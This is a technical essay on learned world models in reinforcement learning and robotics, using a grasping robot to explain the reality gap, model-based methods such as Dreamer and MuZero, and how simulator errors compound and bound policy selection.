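# Learned world models and whether selection in simulation can stand in for selection in the real world

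## Selection in the world and selection in a model of it

A world model is a computer program, learned from data, that predicts what an environment will do next in response to an action. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the term to machine learning in 1990. Engineers now use such models to train game-playing agents, to rehearse rare traffic situations for self-driving cars and to test robots, which can fail many times in a model without breaking anything.

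Much of what people do inside a world model is selection, meaning they produce variants, score them and keep the best. Other examples of selection include training by reward, choosing among wing designs, and natural selection, where the score is survival and reproduction. Real-world selection scores variants by what happens in the actual environment, while simulated selection scores them with a program. How far the program's score can stand in for the real one is an open question.

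Suppose a robotics team wants to find the best of 1,000 grasping policies, which are rules for moving a robot hand to pick up household objects. The team can test them all on a real robot, or run them in a simulator and trust the scores.

### The terms, on a robot hand

The environment is everything the policy acts on: the arm and hand, the mug, and the table. Its state is its complete condition at one instant, including the exact position of the mug and how slippery the glaze is. The robot has no access to most of the state and works from observations such as camera images and joint angles. An action is a command to the motors, and a policy is the rule that turns observations into actions.

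A reward is a number that marks how well things are going at a given step. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDex*, built a robot cell that tests grasps without an operator, and they count a grasp as a success if the object rises 5 cm and stays up for 3 seconds. A matching reward would be 1 at the end of those 3 seconds and 0 at every other step. The return adds up the rewards of a whole run and discounts later ones:

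return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the start, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a factor usually a little below 1. With γ at 0.99, a success at step 100 is worth about 0.37 and a success at step 200 about 0.13, so discounting favours quick grasps. Without discounting (γ = 1), the average return of a grasping policy is just its success rate, which is what the team cares about.

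A simulator is any program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Engineers write some simulators by hand, from equations for rigid bodies and friction. A world model is a simulator that a learning algorithm has fitted to recordings. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) defines the term more broadly, as learned models of the dynamics, the reward and the range of tasks. The reward model matters a good deal for selection, because a program can get the physics right and still be wrong about whether the hand lifted the mug. A rollout is one run of a policy inside a simulator. The policy picks an action, the simulator predicts the result, the policy picks its next action from that prediction, and so on until the grasp ends.

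Write J_real(π) for the average return of a policy π on the robot and J_sim(π) for its average return in the simulator. The reality gap for that policy is the distance between them:

gap(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Usage varies. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call this quantity the performance gap and keep "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments, such as wrong friction, idealised cameras or a battery whose voltage never sags. They have good reason to separate the two. In their view, no simulator can replicate the real environment exactly, and none needs to, because a policy that is robust to the differences can earn much the same return in both. So the team can't decide whether to trust a simulator just from knowing that it is imperfect.

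### What a real trial gives, and what it costs

When a policy is tested on a real robot, its score reflects what physically happened, such as whether the mug slipped out of the robot's hand. The score doesn't depend on assumptions about friction or finger pads, so it can't misrepresent the world in the way a simulator's score can.

Selection in the real world can be wrong in other ways. The team may have measured the wrong thing. Choi and colleagues point out that lifting and holding an object does not show that the grasp would suit using a tool or handing it over. The lab may also differ from the kitchen where the robot will work, or a policy may do well in a few trials by luck. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, 20 trials estimate that rate only to within about 22 percentage points either way (at 95% confidence), and 100 trials to within about 10. Choosing the best of many policies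 makes this problem worse. If 1,000 policies each had a true success rate of 50%, the top scorer after 20 trials each would typically have 17 successes, an apparent rate of 85%. After 100 trials each, the top scorer's apparent rate would still be about 66%.

Real trials are noisy, but as they accumulate, a policy's average score on the robot converges to J_real. With more simulator rollouts, the average converges to J_sim instead, and no number of rollouts is enough to measure how far J_sim is from J_real. I think most of the difference between the two kinds of selection comes from this gap, because a simulator's scores can be precise and repeatable but still wrong.

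Choi and colleagues measured how much physical testing adds to selection in simulation. They built two libraries of grasps from the same generator. One held every candidate that had passed checks in simulation, and the other held only those that had also worked on the robot. Over 515 new trials with 20 objects, grasps from the simulation-only library succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 76% for grasps from the physically tested library. However, the simulated checks mostly covered reach and collisions, so a simulator with good contact physics might have narrowed the gap.

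The same cell ran 500 trials in 10.3 hours, or about 74 seconds each, with an estimated 12 minutes of human attention. At that pace, 20 trials for each of the 1,000 policies would take 17 days around the clock, and 100 trials each would take 86 days. The cheap robot arms of *REPLAB* (2019) managed about 2,500 simpler grasps per day per cell, which would reduce the totals to 8 and 40 days. A patient team with automated equipment could therefore select among 1,000 grasping policies entirely in the real world.

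Real-world trials are hard on hardware. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016) describes using 6 to 14 robots over several months, by which time the grippers had worn into visibly different shapes. *The Grasp Reset Mechanism* (DuFrene, Nave and colleagues, 2024) puts that project's total at 800,000 grasp attempts. *Rigid-Soft Interactive Learning for Robust Grasping* (2020) reports that collisions cut short 131 of 500 attempts with rigid fingers on rigid objects, and it leaves that dataset out of its later tests.

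Most laboratories lack this kind of equipment. An operator has to arrange, reset and score each trial, which limits many studies to a few dozen trials, according to *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026). *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) gives the usual range as 10 to 60. With 60 trials, a team could test at most 60 of its 1,000 policies. In a survey of 113 methods for dexterous robot hands, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) found that only 70 papers state how many trials a reported success rate is based on.

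Grasping is also an easy case, since a trial lasts about a minute. Yang gives harder examples. A single action by a machine-learning engineering agent may be a training run that lasts days, and validating a scientific result can take months. An agent that learns by trial and error in someone's live account could move their money.

Simulators avoid most of these problems. Modern ones run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, faster than real time, as Aljalbout and colleagues describe. They also let the team start every policy from exactly the same position. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) claims this advantage for learned simulators too. But scores from a simulator may be wrong, and selection can make this worse by favouring policies that score well because of the simulator's errors, a problem known as model exploitation.

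### A slow true score around a fast doubtful one

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen suggests that many systems consist of two nested loops of optimisation. The outer loop is slow and wasteful, but it is scored on real outcomes such as death, bankruptcy or reproductive success. The inner loop is fast and learns a lot from little experience, but it works towards a substitute score that may be mistaken. The outer loop constrains the inner one by eliminating whatever the inner loop gets badly wrong.

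His main example is a company. If its only feedback were whether it went bankrupt, it would get one bit of information about millions or billions of decisions on hiring, rent and advertising, and nobody could tell which decision did the damage. So companies rely on internal measures, such as the number of daily users, which are available quickly and can be tied to particular decisions. Those measures can diverge from profit, and a company that follows them too far eventually fails.

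In a second example, from machine learning, DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play capture-the-flag in the video game Quake. Each agent learned from the points it earned during a match, while a slower process used match results to replace weak agents with mutated copies of stronger ones. The slower process corrects for agents that earn many points but still lose the game for their team.

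The grasping team's simulator belongs in the inner loop and its robot in the outer loop. Branwen's closest example is PILCO, an algorithm that learns a statistical model of its environment and uses it to plan. He says PILCO can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in as few as 10 attempts, while standard methods that learn without a model can struggle to do it in 10,000. PILCO needs so much computation that it was limited to problems not much harder than that one. Branwen also notes that large companies already solve planning problems with millions of variables, and he expects planning to keep spreading.

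He rejects planning with no outer check. Reliance on the true score can and should shrink, he writes, but "a reduction to zero is undesirable" as long as the inner loop settles on a different optimum from the true one. The argument depends entirely on that condition. If the policy with the highest J_sim also has the highest J_real, the condition does not hold, and under the two-loop picture the team has no reason to keep testing on the robot. The condition does not hold in Go, because a program that applies the rules of Go is the environment and not an approximation of it. With a robot hand, the team needs real trials to find out whether it holds.

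A true score is not enough for progress, though. Branwen observes that markets improve companies only slowly, because a successful company cannot copy itself and its spin-offs lack whatever made it good. Grasping policies are software and can be copied perfectly, so a real trial should improve the robotics team's policies more than a bankruptcy improves the companies in an economy.

### Three claims about what a simulator can do

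"Simulation can stand in for reality" may mean any of three things, and people often use evidence for a weak version to support a strong one.

The most modest claim is that a simulator can reduce the number of real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) combines many simulated runs with a few real ones, which are used to correct the simulator's bias. This method needed 20–25% fewer hardware trials to estimate a policy's success rate with similar precision. The paper also describes a case in which the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help. The grasping team might hope for a much larger reduction by using the simulator to cut 1,000 policies to 20, then giving each of those 100 real trials. These 2,000 trials would take about 41 hours in the automated cell instead of 86 days.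 But the simulator might discard the best policy, which would then never get a real trial. The method of Badithela and colleagues avoids this risk.

Screening of that sort depends on a stronger claim, that a simulator can rank candidates in the same order as real-world tests would. Correct ranking does not require correct scores. A simulator that added ten percentage points to every policy's success rate would have a large reality gap but still pick the best policy, whereas errors of only two points, in different directions for different policies, could reverse the order of two policies with similar success rates. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports an error similar to the first kind. Its world model made tasks easier than they were on the robot, but its scores followed the real differences between policies better than those of an earlier model. The test covered three policies,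 with only five real rollouts per policy and task. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, report a correlation of 0.95 between simulated and real success rates, again with three policies, over four tasks. These results are encouraging, but ranking three policies is much easier than finding the best of 1,000, where the top policies may differ by a point or two.

The strongest claim is that a simulator can replace real trials altogether. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes work that does this for training, using learned simulators instead of repeated physical trial and error. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), a policy practises inside a world model that predicts touch as well as vision, a second learned model scores the outcomes, and the robot collects no new data. But each simulated run starts from a real observation, and the researchers judge the simulator by comparing its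 success rates with those of real runs. Yang argues for doing most training and evaluation inside world models, but keeps occasional real interaction for gathering data and for validation.

Under full replacement, the team would ship the policy with the highest simulated score without ever trying it on a robot. Some argue that this can never be entirely safe, for example because nobody can sample future events before they occur. But the team may not need it to be entirely safe. Its potential loss is the difference in J_real between the best policy and the one selected in simulation. If those two policies succeed 90% and 88% of the time, the team loses two percentage points and saves weeks of robot time. If the selected policy succeeds only 34% of the time, the time saved does not justify the loss, and without real trials the team will not find out until customers report the failures.

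## How a world model is learned and how an agent is trained inside it

The robotics team has to build a world model from recordings of a real robot before it can select grasping policies in that model. Most systems repeat a cycle in which they gather data in the environment, fit a model to it, improve a policy inside the model, and use that policy to gather more data. They differ mainly in what the model predicts and how often they collect new data from the environment.

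### The loop, step by step

The data consist of transitions, each of which records an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. One transition might record the mug upright, a command to close two fingers, a reward of 0, and then the mug leaning to the left. Early transitions come from a random policy, a hand-written one or people at the controls, because the team hasn't trained a policy yet.

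Next, a neural network called an encoder compresses each image into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, and most of them describe the table and the lighting. One image doesn't show how fast the mug is moving or what the fingers are hiding, so the encoder also takes in earlier observations and actions.

A predictor then learns how the latent state changes. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write it as a probability distribution:

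p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

The predictor takes the latent state s and the action a at step t and assigns probabilities to the next states, observations (o) and rewards (r). A distribution suits grasping better than a single prediction because the same squeeze may hold a mug one time and drop it the next. Training adjusts the networks so that they assign high probabilities to the recorded transitions.

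*DreamTest* (2026) describes the recurrent state-space model, the design behind the early versions of Dreamer, a line of agents that Danijar Hafner began in 2019. During training it estimates the latent state twice at every step. One estimate, the posterior, uses the current observation. The other, the prior, has to predict the same state without it. A simplified form of the training objective is to minimise

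L = −ln p(oₜ | sₜ) − ln p(rₜ | sₜ) + β · KL(posterior ‖ prior)

The first term is large when the latent state holds too little information to redraw the image, and the second is large when the latent state gives the wrong reward. The last term, weighted by β, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It pulls the prior and the posterior together, which makes simulation possible because a simulated grasp has no camera image and the program must use the prior alone.

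For a rollout, the program picks a moment from the recordings, encodes it, and runs the policy forward from there. Researchers call this imagination or, as in *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026), dreaming. Errors in one prediction can carry over into the next and grow.

Long rollouts are costly, so many systems stop after H steps and let another network, the value function V, estimate the return from that point on:

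imagined return = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_(H−1) + γᴴV(s_H)

If lifting the mug takes 100 steps and the rollout lasts 15, every reward in the rollout is 0, and the score depends entirely on how well V's estimates separate promising grips from poor ones. The program then changes the policy so that actions with higher imagined returns become more likely.

Finally, the team runs the improved policy on the robot and adds the new transitions to its data. This step matters because a better policy reaches situations that the old recordings don't cover. If the first policy never got a mug off the table, the model has no data on mugs in the air. In short:

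```
D = transitions from a first, crude policy
repeat:
    fit the encoder, predictor and reward model to D
    repeat many times:
        s = latent state of a moment drawn from D
        roll the policy out from s for H predicted steps
        return = predicted rewards + V(last state)
        update the policy towards higher returns
        update V to match the returns
    run the policy in the real environment
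    add the new transitions to D
```

After the first batch of data, only the last two lines add information about the real robot. Every score in the inner loop is an estimate of J_sim from a learned reward model.

### How the main systems differ

Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, mixes real and imagined experience at every step. The agent acts once in the environment and uses the result to update both its model and its estimates of how good each action is. It then makes a set number of imagined updates using the model alone. For each one, it picks a state it has visited and an action it has tried there, and learns from the model's predicted result as if it had just happened. In a maze example from Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, an agent without imagined updates takes about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance, while one with 50 imagined updates per real step takes about 3.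 The imagined updates spread the consequences of each real discovery to other states sooner, but add no new information about the maze.

In the 2018 paper *World Models*, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that a policy could train entirely inside the model. For a task that involved dodging fireballs in the video game Doom, they recorded 10,000 games of random play and fitted an encoder and a predictor to the recordings. They then selected among small policies, called controllers, by scoring a population of them on simulated games, breeding new ones from the best, and repeating the process. Controllers learned to exploit the model's errors, so the researchers made its predictions more random. In the actual game, the resulting controller survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, where 750 counted as solving the task.

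One round of data collection was enough for Doom because even a random player encounters many fireballs. A random grasping policy would rarely lift a mug, so the robotics team would need to collect data more than once.

The first Dreamer (2019) trained its agent with gradients instead of evolution. Its model is a differentiable function, so a program can work backwards through a rollout and calculate how a small change in each action would alter the predicted return. DreamerV2 (2020) reached human-level scores on Atari games. DreamerV3 (2023) used a single configuration for more than 150 tasks and learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft by playing it.

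All three kept returning to the environment for data. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed that step. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learns only from a fixed set of recordings, which is how a team would have to work if it could not risk a half-trained policy on its robot. Training has three phases:

1. A tokenizer learns to compress video frames, and a large transformer learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions.
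2. The same transformer learns to imitate the recorded players on a set of tasks and to predict rewards.
3. The policy improves by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts, each of which starts from a recorded moment. The transformer stays frozen.

The transformer learns to predict by removing noise. Training mixes each compressed frame x₁ with random noise x₀ in a proportion set by τ, so that x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁, and the network has to recover the clean frame. It can generate a new frame in 4 passes, whereas typical diffusion models, which generate images and video in this way, need 64 or more. To keep small errors from building up, Hafner and colleagues train the network to predict the clean frame directly instead of the direction from noise to frame. During rollouts, they also add a little noise to its past inputs so that it can tolerate errors in the frames it has generated.

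In the third phase, the policy update makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the value function had predicted, and less likely if the return was lower, regardless of the size of the difference. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the policy that imitated human players, and so fairly close to situations that the recordings cover. The discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% as much as an immediate one.

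The test was to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions chosen from raw pixels. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 is the first agent to do this purely from recorded data, and that it substantially outperforms VPT, an earlier offline agent from OpenAI, while using a hundredth of the data. This is strong evidence that a policy can learn a long task without practising it in the real environment. But being first to obtain diamonds is a weaker result than obtaining them reliably. Minecraft is also software with fixed rules, so a learned model may copy it more easily than it can copy the contact between a rubber fingertip and a wet mug.

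DeepMind's MuZero (2019) changed what the model predicts. It never redraws the board or the screen. One network turns the observations into a hidden state, a second takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and a reward, and a third reads off a value and a set of promising moves. Training runs this model forward for K steps along a recorded game and adds up the errors:

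loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error), for k = 0 to K

MuZero's model is trained to predict the rewards the agent received, an estimate of the return it went on to get, and the moves that a search preferred. MuZero uses the model mainly for that search. Before each move in a board game, it simulates 800 sequences of moves in the model's hidden state. It played Go, chess and shogi as well as its predecessor AlphaZero, although AlphaZero was given the rules for its search and MuZero had to learn a substitute.

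A model of this kind only has to be accurate about whatever affects the return, a property known as value equivalence. This avoids much of the work of modelling irrelevant details such as wallpaper and shadows, but it also ties the model to one reward. If the grasping team first rewarded lifting the mug and later wanted the robot to hand it over by its handle, a hidden state fitted to lifting might not include the handle's position.

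### Video models that respond to actions

Recent world models often produce video. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) notes that "world simulator" has become an informal label for 3D scene generators, non-interactive video generators, and interactive environments such as DeepMind's Genie series. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) likewise finds the concept of a world model loosely defined, since it also covers models that generate future observations and actions together.

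A world model can be used to select between policies only if its predictions depend on the policies' actions. A video generator could produce a convincing video of a hand lifting a mug whatever the motor commands were, and every policy would then get the same high score.

Hafner and colleagues compare Dreamer 4's world model with Genie 3, which learned from varied real video and games. They say models like Genie 3 can generate many kinds of scene and simple interactions, but struggle with the precise physics of objects and often need many processors to run one scene in real time. Dreamer 4's model runs in real time on a single graphics processor and handles Minecraft's object interactions more accurately than earlier models. However, its range is far narrower than Genie 3's, and the comparison comes from Dreamer 4's own developers.

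Data are another obstacle, because most video on the internet has no record of anyone's actions. Dreamer 4 uses a learned placeholder where the action is missing. Hafner and colleagues found that the model could learn most of what it knew from unlabelled video and needed only a little footage with recorded actions to learn how to respond to them. If this carries over to robots, the grasping team could use ordinary video to teach its model how mugs behave, and save robot time for teaching it what each motor command does. Zidan and colleagues list other large models that companies are developing for physical tasks, including NVIDIA's Cosmos and Meta's V-JEPA 2, which they connect with robot planning.

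### What a capable agent must have learned

Many successful agents have no explicit world model and learn by trial and error which action to take. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent trained this way must still learn a model of the world to become general, a difficulty that some researchers have hoped to avoid.

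The theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to reach it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the mug, then gripping it, then lifting it, and the number of subgoals is its depth. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's. The environment must have a finite number of states, fully visible to the agent, and at least two actions. It must be possible to get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities must not change over time. The agent must also choose its actions deterministically.

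Under these conditions, someone who sees only which actions the agent picks for which goals can work out the environment's transition probabilities. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof relies on offering the agent carefully chosen either-or goals. Suppose a mug slips from a certain grip 30% of the time. The agent can press a left button and aim for at most k slips in 20 attempts, or press a right button and aim for more than k. An optimal agent presses the button for the likelier outcome. When k is 5, the probability of at most k slips is 42%, so the agent presses right. When k is 6, the probability is 61%, so it presses left. An observer who has never seen the mug can infer the 30% slip rate from the switch at 6 out of 20. Repeating this for every state and action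 gives a complete model of the environment.

For an event with a probability of 50% and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 11 percentage points at depth 50 and about 2 at depth 1,000. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 must contain a fairly accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. But the agent might have learned nothing about rare events, such as a mug's handle snapping off, because the bound for an event with a probability of 1% is about 2 points at depth 50, twice the probability itself. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

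The method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The grasping robot breaks several other assumptions. A smashed mug can't become whole again, grippers wear down, and the camera doesn't show everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can't fully see. Cifuentes points out that the goals in the hidden-state extension refer to the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals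 referred only to what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The proof also sets no penalty for taking a long time, and Cifuentes notes that adding one might make the result false.

Richens and colleagues note that the theorem shows a model is encoded in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also does not establish which world the model describes. An agent competent only inside a simulator can satisfy the theorem's conditions there, and an observer would then recover the simulator's transition probabilities, including the wrong ones.

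### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

The theorem assumes an agent that can reach many goals. Predicting recorded sequences is a much easier task, and a network that does only this may have learned far less. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on planetary orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error).

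In Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To test whether the transformer had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict forces, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

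The same network had predicted the orbits very well, and that may be enough for forecasting where planets will be. Johannes Kepler could predict planetary positions from ellipses before anyone had a theory of gravity. But ellipses are little help in working out what a rocket engine would do to an orbit, and selection depends on the effects of actions. A world model that had learned patterns in how mugs move, but not the forces behind them, could predict the recorded grasps accurately and still fail on a new kind of grip.

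*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the network was set up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting code, so the codes for neighbouring positions began no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, the codes reflected the true positions only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training, which limited the build-up of errors. Their network then fitted ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it began to represent Newtonian forces.

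So ordinary transformers can learn the law from orbits. However, Liu and colleagues already knew the law, and they gave the network fewer past positions because in Newtonian mechanics the next position depends only on the last two. A team modelling soft fingertips on wet glaze has no such simple law to guide its design.

### Maps, detours and the choice of training data

A similar dispute concerns whether transformers trained on taxi directions learn the street plan of Manhattan. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides. By the usual measure, the networks had learned the plan, since nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal. But two partial routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination should allow the same onward turns, and even the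 best network got this right only half the time. The map the researchers drew from its routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets.

These errors mattered when the networks had to take detours. Without detours, a network trained only on shortest routes produced valid routes 99% of the time. When random legal turns replaced 1% of its choices, that share fell to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. A network trained on random walks through the city still produced valid routes 97% of the time when random legal turns replaced half of its choices.

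The random-walk network was much larger than the shortest-route one and was trained on about 30 times as many routes, so the comparison is not entirely fair. But for a third network, as large as the random-walk one and trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes, the share of valid routes also fell to 3% when detours replaced 10% of its turns. The variety of the routes therefore seems to matter more than the size of the network. For the grasping team, this is a reason to record clumsy attempts as well as expert ones, because policies under selection will make mistakes, and a model trained only on good grasps has no basis for predicting what happens after a mistake.

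Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and concluded instead that it contained an accurate map but sometimes misrepresented the taxi's position. For 99.4% of intersections, its internal representation gave exactly the right set of legal turns. When they changed the network's internal record of the taxi's position, its next moves changed to suit the new location, which showed that it was using the map. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and when the signal for the current position weakens, the pattern for a wrong intersection can override it.

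For choosing between policies, a network that has a good map but loses track of its position can be as harmful as one with a bad map, because both predict the wrong outcome. Telling the two faults apart matters more for repairing the network. Beckmann and colleagues restored much of the network's performance by strengthening the position signal or removing interference, which would not have worked if the map had been missing.

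They also found that the signal was weakest at least 60 moves into a ride, when the destination was still 20 or more moves away. Only 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides were like this, compared with 5.4% in the test that had produced the impossible map. The network had almost no training on such states, and it reached them by following its own predictions.

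## How prediction errors grow during a simulated run

The taxi network lost track of its position partly because its own predictions led it into states that were rare in its training data. This can happen in any simulated run. The simulation lemma uses the largest error a simulator can make in one step to bound its error in estimating a policy's return. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits the first proof to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002.

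### The simulation lemma

Let rewards lie between 0 and R. The reward error e_r is the largest error in the simulator's predicted reward over all states and actions. The transition error e_p is the largest error, over all states and actions, in its predicted probability of any event at the next step (the total variation distance). If a mug slips 3% of the time and the simulator predicts 1%, e_p is at least 0.02.

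Take one fixed policy, and write V(s) for its real return from state s and V̂(s) for its return in the simulator. Each is the immediate reward plus γ times the average return from the next state s′, so the difference between them has three parts:

V̂(s) − V(s) = [r̂(s) − r(s)] + γ[Ê V(s′) − E V(s′)] + γ Ê[V̂(s′) − V(s′)]

E averages over the next states that really follow, and Ê over those the simulator predicts. The first part is at most e_r. In the second, V can't exceed R/(1 − γ), the return from earning R at every step, so misplacing a share e_p of the probability shifts the average by at most e_pR/(1 − γ). The third part is the same kind of gap one step later. If Δ is the largest gap from any state, then

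Δ ≤ e_r + γe_pR/(1 − γ) + γΔ

and solving for Δ gives the lemma:

Δ ≤ e_r/(1 − γ) + γe_pR/(1 − γ)²

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count towards the return. It is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 10 when γ is 0.9. Reward errors add up over those steps. A transition error can happen at any step and affect every later one, so the resulting error in the return grows roughly with the square of the horizon.

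Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it carries a load, and has a 1% chance per step of permanently dropping the load. The team's model omits the drop but is otherwise perfect, so e_r is 0 and e_p is 0.01.

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Return in the model | 100 | 10 |
| Real return | 50.3 | 9.17 |
| Gap | 49.7 | 0.83 |
| Largest gap the lemma allows | 99 | 0.9 |

Because of the same small omission, the real return is half what the model predicts over the long horizon and 8% below the prediction over the short one. The omission can also change which policy wins. A more careful policy might earn only 0.9 per step but never drop anything. At γ = 0.99, the model picks the careless policy because it scores that policy 100 and the careful one 90, but their real returns are 50 and 90. At γ = 0.9, the model picks the careless policy again, and this time that policy really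 is better, with a return of 9.17 against 9. But the grasping team can't avoid the problem by choosing a low γ, because at 0.9 a grasp that succeeds at step 100 would be worth about 0.00003.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why the lemma allows a gap of 99 when the true one is about 50. The usual proof lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, as if none of it had gone astray already. They instead track how much probability the model and reality still share, which is at least (1 − e_p)ᵗ after t steps. With R = 1, this gives

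Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e_r)/(1 − γ(1 − e_p))

Lobel and Parr construct a two-state environment in which the error reaches this limit, so no tighter limit is possible. The dropped load is an instance of that environment. The difference between the original and new limits matters most for poor models. With e_p at 5% and γ at 0.99, the limit from the original lemma is 495, on a scale that stops at 100, while the new limit is about 83.

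They also apply the lemma to selection. If every policy's simulated return is within Δ of its real return, the policy that scores best in simulation earns at most 2Δ less in reality than the best policy. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a matching result for tasks of H steps that end in a single score between 0 and 1, where errors in the simulator's dynamics can shift the expected score by at most min(1, H·e_p). For a 100-step grasp, a transition error e_p of 0.1% per step allows the simulated success rate to be off by up to 10 percentage points. To guarantee that the team picks a 90% policy over an 88% one, e_p would have to be below 0.01%, even with a perfect scorer.

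These guarantees cover the worst case, and a simulator may do far better. Still, the team couldn't check the condition, because e_p is a maximum over every state and action, including ones that nobody has recorded. Luo and colleagues give a version of the lemma that uses the model's average error on the recorded data, plus a second term that grows as the policy differs more from the one that collected the data. A low error on held-out recordings is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate for policies that act very differently, which are the policies selection is meant to find.

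### When a model runs on its own output

The lemma measures errors in probability, so a model can have a large error by this measure even when its predictions are close. Suppose a model always predicts one exact position for the mug and is always 1 mm off. It assigns a probability of 1 to a position the mug is never in, so e_p is 1 and the lemma gives no guarantee.

In theory, learning with a model should accumulate error no faster than learning without one, and sometimes more slowly, but in practice model-based methods are notorious for compounding errors. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, attributes this discrepancy to how the models are trained. The theory assumes models that output probabilities and are trained to make the recorded outcomes likely, whereas many working systems output a single next state and minimise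 its squared distance from the real one. If a mug tips left half the time and right half the time, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is a mug standing upright, which never occurs. Jiang cites work in which models of raw pixels generated configurations that the real system could never produce, and their rollouts often went badly wrong from there.

How far a small position error spreads depends on the task. Suppose each step of the dynamics multiplies the existing error by K and the model adds a fresh error ε. After t steps, the total is at most

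ε(1 + K + K² + … + Kᵗ⁻¹)

If ε is 1 mm, the error over 50 steps stays below 10 mm when K is 0.9, reaches 50 mm when K is 1, and exceeds a metre when K is 1.1. A mug sliding into a corner is like the first case, because the walls correct its position. A mug pushed across an open table is like the second, and a mug balanced on its rim is like the third.

Small errors in predicted position do no harm where the return changes smoothly with position, as Jiang shows. A mug 1 mm from its predicted position usually has almost the same chance of being grasped well, but it may not if it is at the edge of the table.

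Unfamiliar inputs also raise the fresh error ε itself. During ordinary training, a model predicts the next frames from real ones, but in a rollout only the first input is real. *Persistent Robot World Models* describes this effect in a video model that generates five frames at a time. Once a slightly blurred bowl enters the model's history, the next frames come out more blurred, and within seconds the bowl becomes a shapeless blob. More training of the same kind doesn't help, because the recordings contain no blurred histories and the model never learns to recover from one.

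### Keeping rollouts on track

The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short. Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which Michael Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts each rollout from a state the agent has visited in the real world and runs it for only a few steps. The policy then learns from a large collection of these short rollouts. A five-step rollout can begin at step 60 of a recorded grasp, so the model doesn't have to simulate the first 59 steps. With e_p at 1%, the model and reality share at least 95% of their probability after 5 steps and at least 37% after 100. Luo and colleagues say that methods like MBPO keep rollouts below about 10 steps because of the squared horizon in the lemma.

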